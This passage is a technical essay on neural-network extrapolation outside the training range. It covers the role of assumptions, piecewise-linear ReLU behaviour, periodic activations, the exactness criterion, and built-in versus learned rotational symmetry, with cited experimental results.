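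The right transformation was not enough by itself. When a network replaced the straight-line fit to the logarithms, its error for $x^2$ outside the training range was 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% it had with the raw numbers. Logarithms bring the test inputs closer to the training inputs but, unlike sines and cosines, don't map them back onto the training inputs, so the model still has to continue the line. The same thing happened with real planets. Under Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is a power law in its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets that orbit closer than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested on 481 that orbit farther out. The error was 3.8% for a straight-line fit to the logarithms, 60.9% for a network that received the same logarithms, and 79.0% for a network that received the raw numbers.

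A model can also fit the training data well when one of its assumptions is slightly wrong. In a test with two repeating inputs, Aguilar and colleagues transformed the inputs using sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. The error in the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 with the correct frequency. Outside that range, the error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency. It was 0.554 with no transformation, so a roughly correct assumption still helped. But with four inputs that interact, transforming only some of them gave worse results than transforming none.

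### A few examples from beyond the edge

If two candidates differ mainly outside the window, choosing between them takes the fewest examples when those examples come from outside it. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the gap is now measured on a narrow strip just past the edge. Suppose the noise is still 0.1, and the candidates differ by 0.01 inside the window and by 0.2 on the strip. Four examples from the strip are then enough to choose correctly with probability 0.98, while it would take 1,600 examples from inside the window to do as well.

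Aguilar and colleagues tested this on the sine function, using 200 slightly noisy training examples between $-\pi$ and 0. The task was to choose among four transformations of the input: sine and cosine, powers up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, or none. The usual approach is cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and scores each option on that part. This led to the right choice, sine and cosine, in 81.3% of trials. When the researchers instead scored the options on examples between 0 and $\pi$, they chose sine and cosine every time.

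That strip was as wide as the whole training range. With narrower strips, the method did worse than cross-validation until the strip reached about 5% of the width of the training range. With ten examples from a strip about 20% as wide as the training range, it made the right choice in 99% of trials. The formula for the minimum width had suggested that well under 1% might be enough, but it only guarantees that a difference exists, and a few noisy examples may not reveal it.

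Cross-validation scored well above the 25% expected from random choice, so data from inside the window also favoured the correct assumption fairly strongly. Both methods could manage the task because they chose from four options that included the right one. Examples from the strip could not have excluded a function that follows the sine up to $\pi$ and departs from it afterwards. Adding boundary data widens the window, but the same problem remains beyond the new edge.

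Data from several sources can also narrow the choice. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, trains on several environments, such as different hospitals, and penalises relationships that change from one to another. If cubes are mostly red in one collection of pictures and mostly blue in the next, colour no longer reliably indicates shape. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a historical example. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed disease on foul air had plenty of supporting data, because foul places were unhealthy. More cases of the same kind would not necessarily have corrected them. Germ theory became compelling when new evidence separated bad smells from exposure to microbes. Training on several environments helps for the same reason, but only with things that differ between them, and only if whatever stayed constant in training also stays constant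 in use.

### How this differs from No Free Lunch

David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, support the claim that learning needs assumptions. They apply when every possible function from inputs to answers is equally likely. In that case, the answers already seen carry no information about the others, and all learning algorithms have the same expected error on unseen inputs. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this result to the choice of algorithm. If two scientists have the same favourite algorithms and only one uses cross-validation to choose among them, the theorems give no reason to prefer that scientist's results. A general preference for cross-validation must therefore rest on a belief about which functions are likely.

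Real problems differ from Wolpert's world because similar inputs usually have similar answers, and a learner that assumes this can predict well within its training range. This is the standard reply to No Free Lunch, but it doesn't answer Aguilar and colleagues. The sine and the polynomial are both smooth and simple, so assuming smoothness or simplicity doesn't separate them. Examples from just past the edge of the training range do, whereas in Wolpert's world extra examples give no information about the remaining inputs. Without those examples, a learner can choose between the two functions only by assuming something specific enough to exclude one of them, such as that the function repeats.

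Sterkenburg and Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), draw a less pessimistic lesson from the older theorems. They argue that many standard algorithms take both data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions, and that we can reasonably expect these algorithms only to do as well as possible relative to that model. On this view, failing outside the training range doesn't show that an algorithm is bad if nobody gave it a model that covers inputs outside that range.

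### Learning from the noise

The assumptions so far have been close to knowing the formula. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) relies on a weaker one about where the noise enters. Statisticians usually assume $Y = g(X) + \eta$, where $g$ is the unknown function and the noise $\eta$ is added to its output, so every observation is a noisy value of $g$ at some point inside the training range. *Engression* instead uses $Y = g(X + \eta)$, where the noise is added to the input before $g$ is applied.

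Suppose doctors never prescribe more than 10 milligrams of a drug, but patients absorb more or less than the prescribed amount. Some patients prescribed 10 milligrams will absorb 11 or 12, so their responses contain information about doses that nobody prescribed. If the response always increases with the dose, the patients who absorb the most have the strongest responses. With standard normal noise in the absorbed dose, the 90th percentile of responses at 10 milligrams is exactly $g(11.28)$. A method that predicts only the average response discards this information, so Shen and Meinshausen train a network to reproduce the whole distribution of responses. Larger noise then gives the data information about doses further above 10 milligrams, the reverse of its effect in Proposition 1.

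They prove that this works when $g$ always increases or always decreases. If noise is added after $g$, they need a much stricter condition, such as $g$ being linear. One can partly check inside the window whether noise enters before or after $g$, because noise that enters before $g$ makes responses scatter more widely where $g$ is steep. When the assumption is false, their method falls back on roughly a straight line, which may be wrong but is not extreme.

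Šola and colleagues extend the idea to unseen combinations of drugs. Their model adds up the separate effects of the drugs and includes an interaction term

$$g(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \text{noise})$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the doses and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. Only the weighted sum matters to $g$, so single-drug experiments, with help from the noise, can reveal its value at sums that a combination would produce. Under a fairly long list of further conditions, the single-drug data determine the response to every combination within the tested doses.

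The results on real data are mixed. On one cancer-drug collection, with 11,856 single-drug measurements, the network that Šola and colleagues used had a mean squared error of 1.05 on combinations, against 2.52 for an ordinary network and 1.68 for a model without interactions. On another, with nearly 1.4 million single-drug measurements, the model without interactions had the lower error, 0.73 against 0.82. The interaction assumption evidently didn't improve predictions there, despite over a hundred times as many measurements. On this scale an error of 1 means that a typical prediction is off by one standard deviation of the training responses, so none of these predictions is precise. The network also doesn't enforce all the conditions of Šola and colleagues' theorem, so these results test the general approach more than the theorem.

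Whether training data determine the right answer for an unseen combination can depend entirely on the assumed causal structure. *SEDGE* (2026) considers two causes that never appear together in the training data. If each cause affects a separate set of measurements, combining what the data show about each gives the correct distribution for the two together. Under a different causal structure, the same data do not determine that distribution. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) arrives at a similar but more abstract requirement, that some assumption must link the unseen attributes to the observed ones.

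### Does the assumption have to come from the architecture?

The argument shows that data from inside a window must be supplemented with something else, but it doesn't show that architecture matters more than data. Of the remedies above, boundary examples and additional environments are themselves data. In the sine experiment, the layers stayed the same and only the form of the input changed. That change counts as architecture if a designer builds it into the network, but a user can also make it from outside, and Aguilar and colleagues found that it works on pretrained models without changing their parameters. Pretraining on other material might also supply a suitable preference.

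An architecture that merely permits the right rule may not help much either. Aguilar and colleagues gave one network sines and cosines with adjustable frequencies, so training could in principle find the correct ones. With two repeating inputs, its average error outside the training range was 0.51, compared with 0.56 for a network with raw inputs and 0.003 for one with the correct frequencies fixed in advance. They deliberately started the adjustable frequencies at unsuitable values, so a better starting point might have changed the result. Still, the data in the training range provided little signal for correcting them.

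More data can completely replace an assumption only when the number of relevant cases is finite. A training set can include every colour-shape pair of the blocks, leaving no unseen pairs. But there is no largest number, so some numbers will always lie beyond the range of the training set, and a network's output for them must depend partly on something other than the training examples.

Even with a correct assumption, a network needs enough data. Aguilar and colleagues gave a network the exact sines and cosines for a function that repeats along each of six interacting inputs. With 729 examples, it did worse outside the training range than always guessing the average. With 4,096 it explained about 70% of the variation, and with 15,625 about 99%. The number of examples needed grew roughly as $4^d$ or $5^d$ for $d$ interacting inputs, because the examples still had to cover enough of the repeating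 pattern for the network to learn it.

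## What does a standard network predict outside its training range?

Where the training examples don't determine the answer, a standard network's prediction depends mostly on its activation function, a small formula that designers rarely choose with the task in mind. With the most widely studied activation function, the predictions continue in a straight line.

### Why the last piece never ends

The basic network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is also a component of most larger designs, including transformers. It passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. One such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

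In a network with a single input $x$ and one layer of such units between input and output (a hidden layer), each hidden unit computes $\max(0, wx + b)$. Its graph is flat on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other. The output is a weighted sum of these graphs. Adding straight lines gives a straight line, so the output can change slope only at a breakpoint, and 12 units allow at most 12 breakpoints and 13 straight pieces. Further layers bend these pieces into more pieces, but always a finite number. With several inputs, the pieces are regions of space instead of intervals, and the output is still linear within each one.

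Since the number of breakpoints is finite, there is a last one in each direction. Beyond it, no unit switches on or off, so the slope stays constant.

Suppose a network closely fits $x^2$ on training inputs between −3 and 3. At $x = 3$ the curve has height 9 and slope 6, so the network's last piece is roughly the line $6x - 9$. At $x = 10$ the network predicts about 51, but the true value is 100. The shortfall is $x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2$, which is 1 at $x = 4$ but 9,409 at $x = 100$. In a real network the final slope will differ a little from 6, because the last piece has to fit a stretch of the curve and not just its end.

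### How soon the straight line begins

Counting breakpoints shows only that the network becomes linear eventually. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove this for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, but the last breakpoint could still lie far outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show how quickly a trained network settles into a line. Let the input move away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$, so that it is $tv$ with $t$ growing. For a ReLU network $f$ with one hidden layer and any further step $h > 0$,

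$$\frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The convergence rate is $O(1/t)$. To bring the slope within $\varepsilon$ of its final value, it is enough to go a distance proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes that the network is trained to minimise squared error in the "neural tangent kernel regime", where it is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, but when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions along each direction outside the data.

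Such a network can therefore extrapolate only functions that are nearly linear along each ray from the origin. In the experiments, it failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots but succeeded on linear functions. With suitable training settings, it also succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has kinks but is linear along each ray.

Even when the target is linear, extrapolation depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues prove that the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if it has enough training inputs and they surround the origin in all directions. When they restricted one input to positive values, or held it constant, the errors outside the data were much larger. The architecture suited the task in every case, so the larger errors came from poorer coverage.

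### What more data buys inside the range

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with networks of 12 hidden units and counted the breakpoints where the slope changed noticeably. Networks trained on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced examples had 10, 10, 11 and 12 breakpoints, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of breakpoints barely changed, so most of the improvement must have come from putting them in better places.

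A wider network can approximate $x^2$ with more straight pieces. A line joining two points of $x^2$ a distance $h$ apart is too high by $h^2/4$ at the midpoint. Lowering the line by half that amount reduces the maximum error to $h^2/8$, the smallest possible for a single line. With 13 equal pieces between −3 and 3, this limit is about 0.027, and doubling the number of pieces cuts it to a quarter. The trained networks had errors 1.3 to 14.9 times this limit.

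With $d$ inputs, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ linear pieces, or about a million for six inputs and an error of 0.01. Enough data and units can make the error inside the training range arbitrarily small, but the network still predicts a straight line outside it. A nearly perfect fit to $x^2$ brings the final slope closer to 6, and the prediction at $x = 10$ closer to 51.

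### Smooth activations and transformers

Transformers usually have smooth activation functions, so their MLPs aren't made of exactly straight pieces. Far from the data, however, an MLP's predictions depend on how its activation function behaves for very large positive or negative inputs. The tanh function levels off at both ends, and Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network approaches a constant in every direction. Their proof for ReLU also applies to smooth functions that approach ReLU for large inputs, such as Swish.

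A network using GELU, another common choice in transformers, can rise in a straight line on both sides of its training range. Each GELU unit rises on one side only and goes to zero on the other, but different units can rise in opposite directions. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Of these units, 34 rose to the right and 30 to the left, and the network ended up with slopes of about 5.5 on the right and −5.9 on the left. At $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Up to $x = 6$, however, it followed the curve more closely than a ReLU network or a sigmoid network, whose units level off.

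Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within a layer to a standard average and spread. Doubling an already very large input roughly doubles these numbers, but the rescaling cancels most of the change. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation keeps a network's expected output bounded however large the input gets. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Like the theorem of Xu and colleagues, theirs concerns infinitely wide networks. It covers almost all popular activation functions and many architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by normalisation.

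Endless straight lines therefore poorly describe a typical transformer's predictions, but a bounded prediction can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The normalised networks' outputs levelled off outside the training range in all three cases, and the plain ReLU network did better on the straight line.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about divergence to networks without normalisation whose output can take any value. They cite Kang and colleagues, who found that as inputs become less familiar, convolutional networks and transformers with many inputs tend towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues point out that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than an absurdly large number because it arouses less suspicion.

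Language models also differ in that they read numbers as strings of digits. For them, 1,000,000 is a longer string of familiar symbols than 10, rather than an input 100,000 times farther out. Theorems about rays from the origin are therefore of little use for such inputs.

### Giving the network the right operation

Since a ReLU network can extrapolate straight lines, one remedy is to arrange the problem so that straight lines are all it has to learn. The standard example is finding the shortest route from one town to every other town on a map. The Bellman-Ford algorithm works in rounds. For each town $u$, it takes every neighbouring town $v$, adds the length $w(v,u)$ of the connecting road to the best distance found so far for $v$, and keeps the smallest result:

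$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\left[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\right]$$

A graph neural network has a similar structure. It stores numbers for each town, and in each round an MLP processes the numbers from the neighbours before the network combines the results. Usually the network adds them up, so the MLPs have to approximate the minimum, which they can do only within the training range. If the network takes the minimum instead, the MLPs only have to learn addition. Xu and colleagues found that taking the minimum greatly reduced errors on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths, but made less difference on familiar graphs.

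Changing the input can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues also trained graph networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. The networks extrapolated badly when given raw masses and positions. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one times its displacement from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This added no information, but it left the MLPs with a nearly linear task, and the predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved.

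Building the minimum into a network doesn't guarantee that it will learn the algorithm. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, trained such a network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, with and without a penalty on large weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The training set was a few small graphs, mostly chains of up to five nodes. On test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. On sparser graphs of 1,000 nodes, running the trained network three times in a row raised the error only from 0.0035 to 0.0041 with the penalty, but from 0.018 to 0.095 without it. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the training objective.

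Nerem and colleagues also prove that if the penalised training loss is within a small enough $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, every predicted distance has a relative error of at most $M\varepsilon$, on graphs of any size, where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The penalty in the theorem is based on the number of non-zero weights, whereas the experiments use the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is easier to minimise.

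For functions that repeat, designers can build the repetition into the activation function. Using the sine itself makes training difficult. Shifting a unit's total by a full period leaves its output unchanged, so there are infinitely many places where training can get stuck. Ziyin and colleagues propose a function they call Snake,

$$x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax)$$

which ripples around a straight line but never decreases. The constant $a$ sets the frequency of the ripple. A Snake network continued a sine wave beyond the training range at the right frequency, though with a slightly wrong height. Another continued the yearly temperature cycle of an island south of Tokyo, where ReLU and tanh networks failed.

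Ziyin and colleagues also trained a Snake network on US stock market values up to January 2020. It had the lowest error of the methods they compared over the next four months. A network built to fit cycles keeps predicting them even if they stop, and this one forecast a recession lasting until about early 2022. The market instead reached record highs in 2021.

*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) casts doubt on the method even for simple functions. In its experiments, training often drove a Snake network's frequency to its upper limit and missed the correct solution. When training could adjust the frequency, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function itself. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line, but the proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

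The match also has to hold for the network as a whole. Xu and colleagues tried $x^2$ as the activation function for a quadratic target. Two-layer networks extrapolated well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces powers higher than two.

### The exactness criterion

Rocha and colleagues argue from results like these that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Its parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism for every admissible input, not just near the examples. The formula $x^2$ meets this standard, which they call exactness at inference, but a ReLU network that matches it to within a millionth does not.

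Their best evidence is that the same kind of network succeeds or fails depending on the target. The function $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly. When the training range includes the kink, the network extrapolates with almost no error. If the network failed on $x^2$ because of too little data or poor training, it should fail on $|x|$ too. But being able to represent the target is not enough. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight pieces, but a network trained on three of the teeth will not produce the other 47.

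Adding a roughly suitable component to a network may not be enough either. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on 1,200 values of $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$. The networks with sine activations fitted the training data ten to a hundred times better than a ReLU network. At points farther from the origin than any in the training data, their error was 1.1 to 1.3, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. The target stays between −1 and 1, so always predicting 0 would have given a lower error than either kind of network.

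A program that searched through formulas found $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ itself from the same kind of data. Without sine in its list of operations, even its best formula fitted the training data poorly, a sign that something was missing. There was no such sign with the neural networks, since one of the best-fitting networks was also among the worst at extrapolating.

Rocha and colleagues argue that current fixes work because people supply the structure. People decided that shortest paths need a minimum, that temperatures repeat, or that orientation doesn't matter, as in networks that respect rotation. Each decision helps with one kind of problem, and the next kind needs another decision. On this view, scaling such a network enlarges only the part that approximates. Rocha and colleagues' own formula search needed less help, but it could find the sine only because they had put it on the list of functions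 to try.

### Is bounded error good enough?

Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem, and whether it holds depends largely on what "generalises" means. The criterion is close to true by definition if generalising means agreeing exactly with the mechanism at any distance. But exactness is unnecessary if a prediction only has to be accurate enough to use. The straight-line continuation of $x^2$ is off by 2% at $x = 3.5$, 6% at $x = 4$ and 25% at $x = 6$. The smaller errors may be acceptable to an engineer who needs an estimate slightly beyond the tested range.

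The shortest-path networks are a harder case for the criterion, because they work on graphs of any size. Their trained weights match Bellman-Ford only approximately, yet the error stays in proportion to the true distance. Rocha and colleagues could reasonably answer that such a network has the right form and only its constants are inexact. But this replaces exactness with a weaker condition, and whether that condition is enough depends on the target. A slope of 1.001 instead of 1 is off by 0.1% at every distance, whereas a sine wave whose frequency is 0.1% too high is half a period out of step after 500 periods.

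Small errors matter more when the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Suppose that each of 20 steps adds an error of at most 0.0001. If the steps pass earlier errors on unchanged, the total is at most 0.002. If each step can double the error it receives, the total can reach about 105. Exact steps add no error, however many times they run. Approximation works relatively well for Bellman-Ford, because adding road lengths and taking minima don't magnify errors.

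*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) presents a method that starts from a familiar task and repeatedly applies a learned change to reach a distant one. Far outside the training range, its error was between a fifth and a half of a standard approach's error. But the standard approach's error was so large there that even a fifth of it might be too much.

Methods that search for exact formulas have weaknesses too. *TabularMath* (2026) tested one such program, PySR, on problems whose answers were nearly all larger than any in training. PySR was right 76.5% of the time when the inputs lay within their training range and 69.8% when they did not. A small drop is what one would expect of a formula, but PySR missed almost a quarter of the problems even when the inputs were within range.

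Searching for a formula also takes time. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026) trains a transformer to write down a formula directly, and reports that search methods extrapolate better only if they have 10 to 1,000 times as long. Predictions are then calculated from the formula, so it doesn't matter how the transformer itself would extrapolate. The paper tentatively attributes its results to training on formulas that resemble real physics. If so, the helpful assumption came from the data, although researchers designed the process that generated the data. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), a study of physical laws, likewise recommends merging symbolic models with large networks.

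*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) offers a possible counterexample to the claim that people must supply the rule. It reports that a small transformer learned the XOR rule, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, for patterns whose outcomes the researchers had hidden during training. Methods that interpolate between known patterns scored 0%. Training covered four consecutive time steps, so the later steps the transformer saw may have contained traces of the hidden outcomes. For two bits $a$ and $b$, XOR also equals $|a - b|$, which ReLU units can represent exactly. The result suggests that a network can learn an exact rule that people haven't supplied, but not that it can extrapolate a rule it cannot represent.

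Rocha and colleagues say a network would refute their claim if it approximated a mechanism not made of straight pieces and still matched it exactly under any shift. That standard is almost impossible to meet, because an approximation is by definition not exact. A fairer test, which they also name, is whether performance on such a mechanism outside the training range keeps improving as data or parameters increase. Continued improvement would count against their claim even if the network never matched the mechanism exactly.

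## Should known symmetries be built in or learned from data?

Rotation is one of the easier kinds of structure for people to supply, because they know its exact effect in advance. A function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $g$ if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output transforms along with the input:

$$f(g \cdot x) = f(x) \ \text{(invariant)} \qquad f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x) \ \text{(equivariant)}$$

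In the pictures of blocks, naming a shape is an invariant task and locating it is an equivariant one. Much of the recent research concerns molecules and materials, where a network predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Rotating the group leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it.

### How a network can guarantee a symmetry

The simplest way to build in a symmetry is to give the network only quantities that the transformation doesn't change. For example, a network that receives the distances between atoms instead of their coordinates gives the same output however the molecule is rotated. Another method is weight sharing. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's output by the same amount.

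Forces have a direction, so a network that predicts them needs something more. Suppose its layers hold arrows $v_1$ and $v_2$ and may only stretch them and add them together. For any rotation $R$ and any weights,

$$w_1(Rv_1) + w_2(Rv_2) = R(w_1v_1 + w_2v_2)$$

so rotating the input rotates the output. Applying ReLU to each coordinate separately would break this, because whether a coordinate is negative depends on how the arrow is turned. Such networks can instead rescale a whole arrow by a function of its length. Training changes only the weights, and the equation holds for all weights, so training can't destroy the symmetry.

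Building in a symmetry gives a weaker guarantee for images in practice. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that even networks designed for equivariance violate it, and attributes the violations mainly to aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse to represent fine detail.

### Every direction, but not every distance

Suppose a network must learn the function $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, and all the training points lie on the positive horizontal axis between $r = 1$ and $r = 2$. These examples don't determine what an ordinary network should predict off that axis. A rotation-invariant network first computes $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ and passes only $r$ to an MLP. The point (0, 1.5) has the same $r$ as (1.5, 0), so it gets the same prediction, about 0.44. Because its $r$ lies within the training range, the new point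 is not out of distribution for the MLP.

A point at $r = 4$ is outside the training range, where a ReLU network continues in a straight line. At $r = 2$ the curve $1/r^2$ has height 0.25 and slope −0.25, so the network predicts roughly −0.25 at $r = 4$, whereas the true value is 0.0625.

Rocha and colleagues ran an experiment with the same target. Their invariant networks had an error of 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unseen angles. At unseen distances the error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. They explain this with the rule that a computed quantity is limited by every fitted component used to compute it, and by no others. The invariant network removes the angle before the MLP but passes the distance through it. The design therefore lets someone predict, before training, which kinds of shift a network will handle. The rule doesn't predict how large the errors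 will be under other shifts.

### Rotated copies instead of a guarantee

The alternative is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network trains on randomly rotated copies of each example, with the answers rotated too if they have a direction. This still requires a person who knows the symmetry, but puts that knowledge in the data rather than the layers. Training then covers every orientation, so none is out of distribution.

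*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of a training example a network needs to learn a symmetry from data. The estimate assumes that moving an atom by less than 0.1 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) hardly changes the energy. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångströms, so covering the sphere takes roughly 20,000 rotations. That is feasible, especially as large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in different orientations. Listing 30 neighbouring atoms in every possible order would take $30!$ copies, or about $10^{32}$, and no finite number of copies covers every shift through unlimited space. Nearly all networks in this field therefore build in the symmetries for reordering and shifting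 atoms, including the networks that researchers call unconstrained, and the current dispute is mostly about rotation.

Equivariant layers usually need more computation for their size. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports one comparison in which training an equivariant network took about 61 arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of input, against 6 for a standard transformer. Standard layers also suit existing chips better. But a network that learns the symmetry needs more passes through the data, and it never becomes exactly symmetric. Averaging its predictions over many rotations of the same input reduces the remaining error, but requires running the network many times.

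A built-in symmetry does harm when it is false. A network that is invariant to all rotations cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, whatever data it is trained on. Augmentation with full rotations would teach the same mistake, but a developer can restrict the rotations to small angles. Some symmetries hold only if the network receives extra information. For example, a network that predicts how objects fall can correctly treat all orientations alike only if the direction of gravity is an input that rotates with the scene.

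Building in a symmetry can help even when it holds only approximately. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how simulated objects move, then made the simulated world less symmetric. The equivariant network's error on unseen orientations rose, but it stayed below that of an ordinary network without augmentation even when the symmetry was more than half broken. However, equivariance can reduce performance on familiar inputs. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) presents a network that helps to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. A scale-equivariant version did better than the ordinary one on modified kinds of distribution, but lost some performance on the kind it was trained on. The paper suggests this is because the ordinary version learned the typical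 scale, which helps only while the scale stays the same.

### Tests on unseen orientations

Only some experiments withhold orientations from training to test whether a symmetry helps out of distribution. Wang, a mathematician at Stony Brook University, did this in his main experiment by training on orientations between 0 and 90 degrees about one axis and testing on the rest. The table gives the error in the worst unseen orientations as a multiple of the error in those seen in training.

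| Network | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Equivariant | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, two dimensions | 12.7 |
| Ordinary, three dimensions | 17.2 |
| Ordinary, with copies in all orientations | 1.06 to 1.46 |

As Wang points out, measuring 1.00 only confirms that the code is correct. If the prediction and the true outcome rotate together, the difference between them rotates too, and rotation doesn't change its length. The experiments' findings are the ordinary network's failure and the extent to which augmentation repaired it, since neither was guaranteed. The experiments ran on a laptop, but the same contrast appeared with recorded movements of real robots, where the ordinary network's error grew elevenfold.

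Equivariance guarantees that a network's error is the same on new orientations as on familiar ones, but it doesn't make that error smaller. In three dimensions, the equivariant network's squared error was 43% of the error from predicting no change, which is only moderately good. On familiar orientations, the larger ordinary network did at least as well.

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin, 2024) tests whether an ordinary network can learn about rotation from some handwritten digits and apply it to others. The training data included only some rotations of certain digits. Standard designs, including convolutional networks and transformers, failed to generalise to the missing rotations. Perin's theory predicts success only when the digits look sufficiently different from one another and the rotations in training are close enough together. Success under those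 conditions comes from resemblance to nearby examples, which suggests that a network doesn't transfer what it learns about rotation from one digit to another.

Some data naturally contain enough rotated examples for a network to learn rotational symmetry from them. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trains networks to add fine detail to coarse pictures of a turbulent flow. With more training samples, the networks treated rotated inputs more consistently, even without augmentation. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near its walls, presumably because a wall gives the flow a preferred direction.

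The guarantee can weaken when robots operate outside a simulation. *EquiVLA* (2026) adds approximate rotation equivariance to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and tests them at angles absent from training. More equivariant versions did better, but all the models deteriorated substantially beyond 15 degrees. The paper attributes this partly to the camera set-up and the dataset. Rotating the objects on a table doesn't simply rotate the camera's image of them, so a symmetry of the image covers only part of the change.

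### Accuracy on familiar orientations

In the largest comparisons, the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, including their orientations. A lower error therefore shows that the network uses data or computation more efficiently, not that it handles unseen orientations better.

In 2024, Brehmer and colleagues simulated three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained networks to predict the next position of every surface point from the previous two. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of otherwise similar design, using between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ operations for training. At every level of computation, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's. According to their fitted curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

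They also fixed the compute budget and varied the amount of data. With few examples, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant network, but augmentation closed the gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network remained better. The budgets count theoretical operations, but actual training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant network's many small operations used the chips less efficiently.

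In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of building in symmetries grows with scale. They trained four designs on up to 34 million molecular structures and fitted the error as $L = F C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is the computation used and a larger $\gamma$ means that error falls faster as computation increases.

| Design | $\gamma$ | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
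|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN (equivariant, simple arrows) | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC (distances and angles) | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN (equivariant, more detailed directional features) | 0.403 | 6 times |

Neither augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry changed $\gamma$ for the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave symmetry for the model to learn. But the last three designs all have rotation symmetry built in, so symmetry can't explain the differences between them. Moving from no symmetry to EGNN raises $\gamma$ by 0.03, and moving from EGNN to eSEN raises it by 0.23. Much of the gain seems to come from richer descriptions of geometry, which happen to be available in equivariant form.

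Bigi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different unconstrained design, a transformer that processes each atom's neighbourhood. Their 730-million-parameter version roughly tied with eSEN at identifying stable materials, scoring 0.924 to eSEN's 0.925, where 1 is perfect. On a collection of molecules, a smaller version predicted energies better than eSEN in all seven categories and forces better in five. It trained for three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, though the total computation was probably similar.

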